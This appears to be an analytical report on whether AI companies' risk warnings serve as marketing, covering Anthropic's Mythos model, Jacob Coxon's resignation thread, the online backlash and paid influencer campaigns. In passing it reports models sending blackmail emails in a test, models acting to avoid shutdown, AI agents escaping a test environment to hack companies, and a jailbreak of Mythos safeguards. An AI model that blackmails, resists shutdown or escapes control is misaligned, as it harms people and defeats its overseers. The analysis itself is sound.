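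The link between looking powerful and making money is plausible but hard to measure. Anthropic announced a much better model and a warning about it on the same day, so the rise in valuation that Marcus mentions could reflect either. Separating the two effects would require comparing Mythos with equally impressive models launched without a warning.

Serazio's own research suggests that companies use a different pitch when they pay for advertising. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes that include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. He also describes AI as deeply unpopular. If the warnings are meant to sell AI to the public, they don't seem to be working well, although they could still persuade investors.

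The argument is weakest where it infers motive from benefit, because the warnings are older than the products. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence appeared in 2014, as well as Stephen Hawking and two researchers at a non-profit institute. None of them was selling a chatbot, which undermines the claim in Ball's standfirst that the AI industry imposed the story. Seymour notes that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI.

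AI companies could end up both building AI and warning about it because of who founds and joins them, without anyone planning it. People who expect AI to become immensely powerful are more likely than others to start or join an AI company, and also more likely to fear the result. Seymour adds that the fear helps them justify the work, because they can tell themselves that less careful people would otherwise build powerful AI first. This justification benefits the companies, but it only works for people who believe the warning.

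### How much to discount an interested warning

If a company did warn the public partly for money, its warnings would be weaker evidence of danger than a disinterested person's, but they would not be evidence that the product is safe. A roofer gains from telling a customer that the roof leaks, and a sensible customer gets a second opinion instead of concluding that the roof is sound.

An invented example shows how much a warning might need to be discounted when the company profits from it. Out of 100 new models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe. A company with nothing to gain warns about 18 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 4 of the safe ones, so a model it warns about has an 82% chance of being dangerous (18 out of 22). A company that profits from warnings warns about the same 18 dangerous models but also 24 safe ones, which lowers the chance to 43% (18 out of 42). If the company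 warned about safe and dangerous models at the same rate, the chance would be 20%, the same as without a warning.

So the incentive can make a warning worthless, but it can't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Leigh Phillips similarly writes in Jacobin that the wolves in the fable of the boy who cried wolf are real, and that false alarms do harm because people stop responding. Jones (2026) describes this happening in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. Jones considers rogue AI a serious risk, but on hearing of each new catastrophe now has "no idea" whether it is real or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner".

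To show that a warning is false, a critic has to argue about the AI itself, as Seymour tries to do. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that researchers who say a model "wants" to avoid being switched off are only describing a regular pattern in its output. He says people who predict extinction then treat this description as a real cause that can produce further goals.

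This is a fair warning about loose language, but it doesn't remove the danger. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. The models in Anthropic's blackmail test sent threatening emails whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense. Safety depends on how often such behavior occurs and how capable the system is.

Ball instead objects that journalists treat the people who build AI as authorities on whether it will kill everyone. He describes a television presenter who could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Ball is right that training a language model doesn't qualify someone to estimate the odds of extinction. But AI company employees do know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests, and an interviewer could usefully ask about that instead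 of a percentage.

### What warnings cost

If the warnings were only advertising, one would expect companies to avoid warnings that lose them money. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The government mostly lifted the restriction about three weeks later, after Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered officials more early access.

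Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had given no details in writing but seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards. Nothing shows that Anthropic's public warnings caused the order. But Anthropic had spent two months telling officials and the public that models of this class were dangerous, so it was in a weak position to object when officials treated them as dangerous.

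Anthropic also changed its emphasis. In April it stressed how far Mythos surpassed earlier models. In June it stressed that the flaws found with the jailbreak were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The two statements are compatible, because a model with exceptional abilities can also find minor flaws. Still, Anthropic seems to have chosen the facts that suited it each time.

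Some critics reply that companies want regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. Ingram quotes one who accuses Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic does say that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. An established company could probably afford such a process more easily than a startup. But the June order is a poor example of capture, because it removed Anthropic's best products from sale and left its competitors' products available.

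The possible consequences go beyond one order. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the country has strict safety rules. According to Phillips, the announcement came shortly after the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Such a law would forbid what the leading companies say they are trying to build, so seeking this reaction as a marketing strategy would have been very risky.

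Individuals have given up money too. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his first stock options would have vested, according to Huxiu. Such sacrifices are good evidence that the people who resign are sincere, but not that their warnings are accurate. They are weaker evidence about an employer that continues to sell AI while warning about it.

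No outcome is evidence that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was advertising if every possible outcome would be taken to confirm it. A determined critic can say that withholding the model made it seem powerful, that releasing it made sales, and that a government ban made it seem more powerful still. Tests of what the model can do are more informative, because they could have shown that Anthropic was wrong.

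### Was Mythos as capable as Anthropic said?

The clearest result came in July, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK that effectively halved its key strength. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

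Anthropic published this result and had an incentive to make it sound impressive. But HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), and they had no interest in promoting Claude. The result is only a limited test of the April warning, because Anthropic had warned about flaws in software that people use every day, and HAWK was a mathematical design that nobody had deployed.

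For software, the best evidence is the number of recorded flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That share of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too.

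These figures support the claim that AI had become very good at finding flaws. They include flaws found with other companies' models, so they don't show that Mythos was uniquely good at it. They also don't show how much damage an early public release would have done.

They are also less flattering to Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a fix on record, seven months after Anthropic promised to give defenders a head start. Some of the reports may turn out to be wrong or trivial, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without anyone updating the ledger. If most of the flaws are real,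 the low number of fixes weakens Anthropic's claim to have made software safer but strengthens its case for keeping the model away from attackers.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos was therefore broadly right about what the model could do, and it was probably good for the company too. Serazio allows for this when he writes that the risks and the rewards of a stock-market listing can both be real. Extinction warnings are much harder to check. A company can ask cryptographers to confirm an attack within a day, but it can't demonstrate in advance that a future system would escape control and kill people. Mythos's success at finding bugs is only indirect evidence that one might.

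## Jacob Coxon's resignation thread and the reaction to it, September 2026

Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic when he posted seven messages on X on 8 September 2026, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic, by contrast, had a product to sell when it warned the public about Mythos. Coxon's first message had 169 million views within five days, about twice as many as Shumer's essay. Other researchers had resigned from the same AI companies with similar warnings and reached a small fraction of that audience, so the thread is a good case for studying why some warnings spread further than others.

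### What Coxon wrote

The whole thread is about 340 words long. In order, Coxon made these points:

1. He had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company was acting responsibly, and both were racing towards superintelligence that improves itself.
2. AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources.
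3. The people building AI believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This was "not a marketing stunt", and if anything executives sound calmer in the press than in private.
4. Many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they carried on because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.
5. No private company should launch this gamble from its own Slack, a workplace chat service. Trying to make superintelligence safe in a hurry should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better way.
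6. He was optimistic about coordination. Recent incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace, but preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".
7. Researchers at AI companies should consider calling for different conditions instead of keeping their heads down.

Coxon is 27, British and a mathematician by training. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. That job let him see closely how fast the models were improving, but he was not a safety researcher.

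People disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he said four months, which left him two months short of the six that employees need before their first shares vest. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), repeats the four months but also cites a report that he joined in July, and they can't both be right. A July start would fit better with the six weeks that some critics mention. Even by his own account, he spent nearly 90% of those three years at OpenAI, which a quick reader of the first post would not guess.

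Coxon's short stay weakens some of his claims more than others, because four months at Anthropic was long enough to hear what colleagues feared but not to learn how the company behaves under pressure. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

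These answers are much gentler than "Neither company is acting responsibly". They can be reconciled with it because Coxon thinks no company can build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He had explained this to the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview reprinted by To Vima, before he posted the thread, so he didn't soften his position after criticism, as Shumer may have done. He had both versions ready and put the harsher one on X. That looks like mild tailoring, although the first post is only 39 words long and had little room for qualifications.

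Coxon told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still has equity in OpenAI, which might gain value if people believe AI is immensely powerful but would probably lose value under the ban he suggested. His equity is therefore weak evidence about his motives.

### How far it spread

By 25 September the post had 173 million views, about two thirds of which came within roughly a day. Axios reported more than 115 million on 9 September, and the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) more than 150 million on 10 September. A copy of the post in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows 169 million views, 791,000 likes and 164,000 reposts by the middle of the month.

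As with Shumer's essay, some people treated the view count as a count of readers. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) wrote in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that "a hundred million-plus people" had read the post within a day. X also counts views for each post in a thread separately. The well-known figure is for the first post, which contains no proposals, and nobody has reported how many people read as far as the sixth.

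*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the thread with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". The table compares the three cases with the four explanations people have offered for the difference in reaction.

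| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | 173 million |
| Senior colleagues agreed in public | No | No | Yes |
| Plain wording | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recent break-ins by AI agents | No | No | Yes |
| Newspaper interview ready in advance | None known | None known | Yes |

Coxon's thread had all four advantages, so comparing these three cases can't show how much each advantage mattered. X may also have shown popular posts to more people in 2026 than in 2024, which could explain some of the gap with Leike. It can't explain the gap with Sharma, because Sharma resigned in the same month that Shumer's essay went viral.

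Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's had one for every 1,030. Sharma's post therefore got about five times as many reposts per view. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Coxon, since a post that spreads beyond interested followers reaches many people who don't care about the subject. But it suggests that his post spread less because people were unusually eager to share it than because many people saw each share or X recommended it.

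Coxon's thread also doesn't seem to have spread mainly through people arguing about it. The post got about 40 likes for every reply, and roughly three times as many likes per view as Shumer's essay.

### Testing the explanations

Paddo argues that the thread went viral because insiders confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". Two of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. After earlier resignations, colleagues had mostly stayed silent.

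The timing fits this explanation. The number in an X post's web address encodes when it was posted, which shows that Hubinger replied 83 minutes after the thread, Benton three and a half hours after it, and Marks just over six hours after it. By the next morning, Stanciuc (2026) had reported Hubinger's agreement in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and the story had shifted from a resignation to what the company's own safety staff thought of its prospects.

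But senior people had agreed with such warnings before without drawing nearly as strong a response. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Paddo also lists Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" among the replies that made Coxon's thread spread widely, but the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the call came from a blog post Pachocki had published two days earlier.

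Plain wording probably helped Coxon get more attention than Sharma. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Sharma wrote about how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". PC Gamer mocked the letter as an "epic vaguepost" and suggested that ChatGPT would have written a better one. Coxon named two companies and accused them of risking everyone's lives. But Leike's post was just as clear, and it got less than 4% of Coxon's views. Leike accused OpenAI of having the wrong priorities, which sounds less urgent than a threat to readers' lives.

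The events of the preceding months better explain the difference between Coxon and the other two. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe a summer in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that it was worse than people had thought. The three campaign against superintelligence and have an interest in making the summer sound alarming, but the hacks are well documented. Coxon mentioned one of them, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

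Reports in August that AI agents were breaking into companies gave readers less reason to dismiss an insider's warning in September. Many Americans were also angry about AI because of electricity bills, jobs and new data centres, which had made it a central issue in the November midterm elections, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the week before the thread, OpenAI had told reporters that its latest model represented artificial general intelligence.

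Still, the July letter came out soon after OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped a test environment, and Pachocki's blog post had nearly the same background as Coxon's thread. Those events may have been necessary for the thread to get attention, but they don't explain why it did and the letter and blog post did not. A story about one young man quitting his job is easier to follow than a letter with 1,100 signatures.

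As evidence of preparation, sceptics noted that the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and that three accounts focused on AI policy quoted the thread within 15 minutes. Goertzel attributes this to a network connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and funds a lot of AI safety work. He describes Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the industry and then chose when to go public, but says Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

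Paddo answers that an early interview under embargo is normal for anyone who resigns with a public message. That is right, but because the practice is so common, the interview can explain only part of the thread's reach. Companies often brief journalists in advance, and hardly any of their announcements get 170 million views. An interview in a major newspaper would still have helped other journalists notice the thread on its first evening, and the platform promotes posts that get early engagement.

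The best guess is that the summer's hacks created an audience for such a warning, the interview gave this one a fast start, and Hubinger's reply made it much harder to dismiss. Luck may also have mattered, since engagement ranking can turn small early differences into very large ones. X could settle most of this by publishing the thread's hourly views and how many came from recommendations, reposts and outside links.

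### News, polls and politicians

Fortune published at least four articles about the thread in about 30 hours. The first was Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Fortune then ran an Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), Lichtenberg's article on why the post went viral, and Forlini's complaint about "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious. By 17 September, Hindustan Times was calling Coxon "the Face of AI Safety" in the headline of *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026).

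The thread may also have raised the salience of AI, meaning how important people say it is compared with other issues. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests salience rose more in a week than in the previous year. That week's rise could still be small if salience had barely changed over the year. For example, if the share of people who named AI as a top issue had gone from 4% to 5% over the year, a rise to 6.5% would be enough. The poll also can't isolate the thread's effect, because other prominent people issued warnings that month and the election campaign was under way.

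Politicians from both parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg also mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause AI development, but Sanders was already working on it before Coxon resigned, so the thread can only have publicized it.

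These responses show that the thread changed what politicians talked about, at least for a while, but they are not evidence that it changed anyone's mind. A legislator who already favours a pause has good reason to mention a post shown to 100 million accounts.

### What the critics said

Most of the criticism was about evidence. Coxon offered no documents and described no incident at Anthropic. His most famous statement is about what people in the industry believe, which his colleagues could confirm. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton are only three people, and a belief can be common inside a company and still be wrong. The security blogger Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and thinks people in the industry have convinced one another of it.

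Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, put the objection more precisely, using a standard way of breaking down a risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the probability that something dangerous happens, exposure is what could be lost, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall complains that people who predict extinction are clear about the exposure, which is everyone, but describe the hazard only as "AI".

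The missing parts can greatly change the estimated risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system escapes human control in the next ten years. If one escape in five would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range. If only one in 500 would, the risk is 0.1%. Coxon gave part of the account when he wrote that AI systems would be able to hack anything and acquire resources, but he didn't explain how such a system would kill people who were trying to stop it. That would be hard to do in 340 words, but without it a reader can't tell whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

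Some critics also repeated the charge, familiar from the Mythos announcement, that such warnings are marketing. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, calls apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype", and Benthall points out that AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. But one of its main selling points to investors was how responsibly it developed AI, and Coxon told a huge audience that it was not acting responsibly.

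Tenbarge's argument about the effect on readers is better supported. After reposting a sceptical thread on Instagram, Tenbarge received many messages from anxious people. Coxon ended his thread with an appeal to researchers at AI companies, who can refuse to work on something, but most of the people who saw it had no comparable choice.

Other critics focused on who was behind the publicity. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, wrote of "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to promote the resignation. This claim has some basis, since well-funded groups do campaign about AI risk and the early interview shows that at least some of the launch was planned. But planning doesn't make a warning false, and paddo notes that Amodei's essay on the same subject a few days later also had a coordinated launch.

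The quarrel was useful to writers on every side. Torres asked for 92 more paid subscribers in the same post, and Tenbarge, who promised in a subtitle to expose a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", put most of the argument behind a paywall. Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters could get one of 1,000 free copies of their book to give to a friend. The thread gave all of these writers an occasion to express views they had already held for years.

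Individual objections reached far fewer people than the thread did. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". His reply had 20,300 views when Osterhout copied it, or about one for every 8,300 views of the original. Replies nearly always get fewer views than the posts they answer. Bremmer may also have been wrong about how long Coxon had been at Anthropic.

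### The backlash

Within days, a larger and more political campaign against AI safety advocates had formed on X. Over several weeks, Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to gather more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

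Johnston found that people had long made such arguments, but that each line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation and around the time of Amodei's essay. Much of the posting came from accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and several political groups that oppose regulation, one of which the firm helps fund. The White House shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

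Johnston concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". The evidence that these accounts have industry ties is fairly good, since many belong to organisations whose interests are public. The evidence that industry figures generated most of the backlash is weaker, because of how he built the sample. Suppose 5,000 accounts attacked AI safety advocates that month and 50, or 1%, had industry ties. A researcher who studied 60 of the loudest accounts might find that half had such ties, but only the 1% figure would describe the backlash as a whole. The loudest accounts do matter disproportionately, so counting views would have been better than counting posts.

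The spikes don't prove coordination either. If ten times as many people are discussing AI safety, attacks on it should also increase roughly tenfold, even if none of the attackers have spoken to one another. A stronger test would compare the attacks with supportive posts over the same days, or look for identical wording. Keyword searches also miss posts that make the same argument in other words, and can pick up posts that mention an attack only to reject it.

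Johnston isn't a neutral observer, because he works at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and runs Model Republic, where his analysis appeared. But he has some experience investigating hidden campaigns. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) describes how he investigated a suspicious email from a supposed reporter and concluded that AI had probably written it.

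He also reports some facts that don't fit his argument. Several of the most active critics had no known connection to the industry, and a few were left-wing writers who consider AI fears industry hype. He concedes many well-funded groups are trying to publicise AI risk and deserve scrutiny too. His data do show that the attention Coxon won for AI safety also gave people who dislike regulation a recognisable group of opponents to post about.

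### Which parts of the message survived

The headlines emphasized the danger Coxon described over the rest of his thread. Stanciuc and Nolan both put "gambling with our lives" in theirs, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) was calmer but also emphasized the danger. None of the three mentions pacing agreements, a temporary ban or Coxon's optimism about coordination.

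Forlini's criticism illustrates the loss. She wrote that Coxon had failed to answer the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" He had in fact suggested agreements between American companies and possibly a ban. Forlini could fairly reply that he gave no details, such as who would enforce a ban or when it would end, and that members of the public can't carry out either proposal. But if a professional AI reporter thought he had offered no answer, most people who saw only the first post can't have known that he had.

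Coxon caused some of this himself. He put the accusation in the first post and the proposals in the sixth, where he begins by saying he is hopeful and ends by saying that companies are not on track. He mentioned the ban in a subordinate clause, as an example of what might be necessary. The term "pacing agreements" needs a good deal of explanation, unlike "gambling with our lives."

The stated risk also grew slightly as people repeated it. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. In the summary at the top of his blog post, paddo changed this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. If the 10% were spread evenly over the ten years, only a little over 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger probably doesn't expect the risk to be spread evenly, but he didn't give a 10% figure for this decade.

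The people who run AI companies did take up the idea of pacing. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to paddo, opens with the same concerns as Coxon's thread: AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed developing ways to pace AI. The thread doesn't fully explain this support, because Amodei had already signed a statement in favour of such work during the summer, along with Coxon and more than 1,000 others.

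Amodei's version of pacing is much weaker than Coxon's. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and by paddo's account he would have Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watch. Coxon had objected to letting a private company decide for everyone how much risk to take. Paddo thinks Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh if outside evaluators get real access, since they could then tell the public when a company breaks its word. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with Coxon without endorsing the temporary ban, the one proposal that would have stopped the company from building a more powerful model.

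## Payments to online creators by both sides of the regulation fight

In 2026, groups on both sides of the fight over AI regulation were paying online creators for videos and posts, much as software companies pay for mentions in newsletters. Viewers often had no way to tell that the creators had been paid. No one has shown that anyone paid to spread Coxon's thread.

### Build American AI and Protect What's Human

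In spring 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI was offering TikTok creators with mid-sized followings $5,000 a video. The group is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). According to Huxiu's summary of the investigation, the creators' script warned that AI safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race. The money arrived within days of posting, and $5,000 is close to a normal month's income for such an account.

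Leading the Future says donors have given or pledged more than $140 million, and it had $51 million in cash in April. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no organisational link to the super PAC and had given it no company money. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026) still calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", which seems to attribute donations from people at OpenAI and Palantir to the companies.

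The best-known campaign on the other side is Protect What's Human, run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014. The announcement by Hardin (2026), *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says only that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million". Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*, reported this maximum as "an $8 million advertising blitz", and people often say that FLI spent $8 million.

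The first round may have cost much less. Hardin mentions an initial "six to seven figure investment" in each of five states, and Huxiu puts North Carolina's share at $1.2 million. If the other four states got $100,000 each, the total would be $1.6 million. FLI doesn't seem to have published what it spent. In North Carolina, the campaign spent the money on local television, streaming and social media advertisements, and also recruited creators through an agency called People First.

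### From the client to the post

In each of these campaigns, an intermediary found the creators, starting from a brief that described the people the client wanted. For Protect What's Human, People First asked for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and its recruitment page repeatedly mentioned hard work, family, faith and freedom. The campaign had no minimum follower count. People First's general guidance tells creators that some campaigns are limited by state, age group, gender, race or ethnicity. According to the Tech Oversight Project, Build American AI's vendors were looking for "left-of-center" influencers whose audiences were interested in family and lifestyle.

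Agencies choose such people because their followers trust them. In a newsletter, People First calls influencer marketing "a trust strategy" and recommends it to campaigns whose ordinary advertisements people ignore or distrust. Someone who has watched a teacher's classroom videos for two years has good reason to think the teacher is sincere, and a paid message from that teacher benefits from this trust.

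Campaigns can script creators' posts loosely or strictly. People First's creators write a draft within a common framework, revise it and post it. In its *DOs and DONTs*, the agency warns them against generic captions and tells them to explain why the cause matters to them personally. A personal explanation can make a paid post more honest if the creator really cares about the cause, but it also makes the post harder to recognise as part of a campaign.

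Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist who makes science videos, described a much stricter script on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organisation offered her a large fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The organisation had already decided which papers she would cite, which warnings she would repeat and how frightened she should look, and she could change very little. It wouldn't name its client, and Hossenfelder refused the offer.

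Nobody has since identified the client, so blaming FLI or any other known group would be a guess. Hossenfelder is also the only source for the story, and a creator gains something by telling viewers about money she turned down. It is still believable because agencies offered fees and scripts in the other campaigns. Hossenfelder also said that people pay for optimistic messages and that most creators don't disclose these deals. The offers one creator receives are weak evidence for "most", though her claim fits what investigators have found.

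People First pays creators within 10 to 15 working days of posting, sometimes at a fixed rate they can't negotiate. Urban Legend, a marketing firm popular with right-wing influencers, instead pays for each click or other action. Paying per click gives creators a reason to make the message as provocative as possible, while creators on a flat fee only have to deliver the message and earn the same however many people see it.

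Many creators don't tell their audience that they were paid. American consumer rules require people to disclose payment when they endorse a product, but a video attacking a bill doesn't sell one. Legal experts told the Texas Tribune (2023) that the methods of Influenceable, a firm that pays people for political posts, did not appear to break campaign-finance or political-advertising rules. One Republican legislator was disgusted enough to consider proposing a stricter disclosure law. The experts' opinion suggests that a creator can hide a payment without breaking the law, but they were discussing one firm in Texas in 2023, so it doesn't establish what the rules require of a video about AI in 2026.

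### Tracing undisclosed posts

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) shows how an outsider can find paid posts. Philip Dowdell noticed that many influencers on X shared shortened links that passed through the same tracking address before reaching an article. The address carried a code for the creator and the campaign. Many of the links ended in a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the traffic. In an old copy of its terms, the firm promises creators "fees for Conversions".

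Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI this way and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Most of the others included no indication of payment. Some of the articles they promoted also appeared to be paid for. Four of the five articles from Trending Politics were labeled "Sponsored" on the site.

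The links are good evidence that Urban Legend tracked these posts but weaker evidence that every influencer earned money, and most don't identify the client. The messages don't point to a single client either. In many posts, influencers defended chip sales to China, which would help Nvidia, while in others they attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". It would be odd for donors close to OpenAI to pay for those attacks. Three of the promoted articles even urged caution about AI.

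Like Johnston's analysis of the backlash, this investigation comes from The Midas Project, which has taken a side in the fight. But the group sometimes acknowledges the limits of its evidence. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, about posts on data centres in Florida, Model Republic concedes that the reappearance of familiar influencers is "not a smoking gun", because they may work for several firms.

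### Grants and sponsorships

Many creators who warn about AI are funded by grants instead. The Future of Life Institute says its Digital Media Accelerator supports creators who are "raising awareness and understanding" of AI. The program had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a *Washington Post* story syndicated in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Grant recipients normally propose the project and write the script, whereas the client in the deal Hossenfelder described was paying for particular sentences.

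Some arrangements fall in between. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society. The rule did not specify what opinion they should express. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs.

Sponsorship gives the funder a bigger role. ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 for all the videos on its own channel. A single video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. Hank Green, a YouTube science presenter who arranged the SciShow episode, told the *Post* that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI evidently hadn't bought his opinion, but someone who watched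 only the sponsored episode would have learned more about ControlAI's concerns than about Green's doubts.

The blog fromjason.xyz objects to the groups behind the claims in Green's AI videos. It describes the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, as a billionaire-funded lobbying firm that wants much the same laws as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Viewers should know about the billionaire funding, but the claim about shared aims is harder to accept when OpenAI's president is funding a super PAC that fights such laws.

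Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who belongs to the AI safety movement, rejects the idea that its warnings are meant to help AI companies, but worries that many of its members are "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money on both sides has polarised the debate and drawn attention away from civil rights. On that view, even a fully disclosed grant does some harm, because issues without rich donors get fewer videos.

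Grants to journalists raise the same concerns, and readers may be less prepared for them because they expect reporters to be more neutral than YouTubers. Ties to the industry also matter, and the *Post* disclosed in its story about these creators that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

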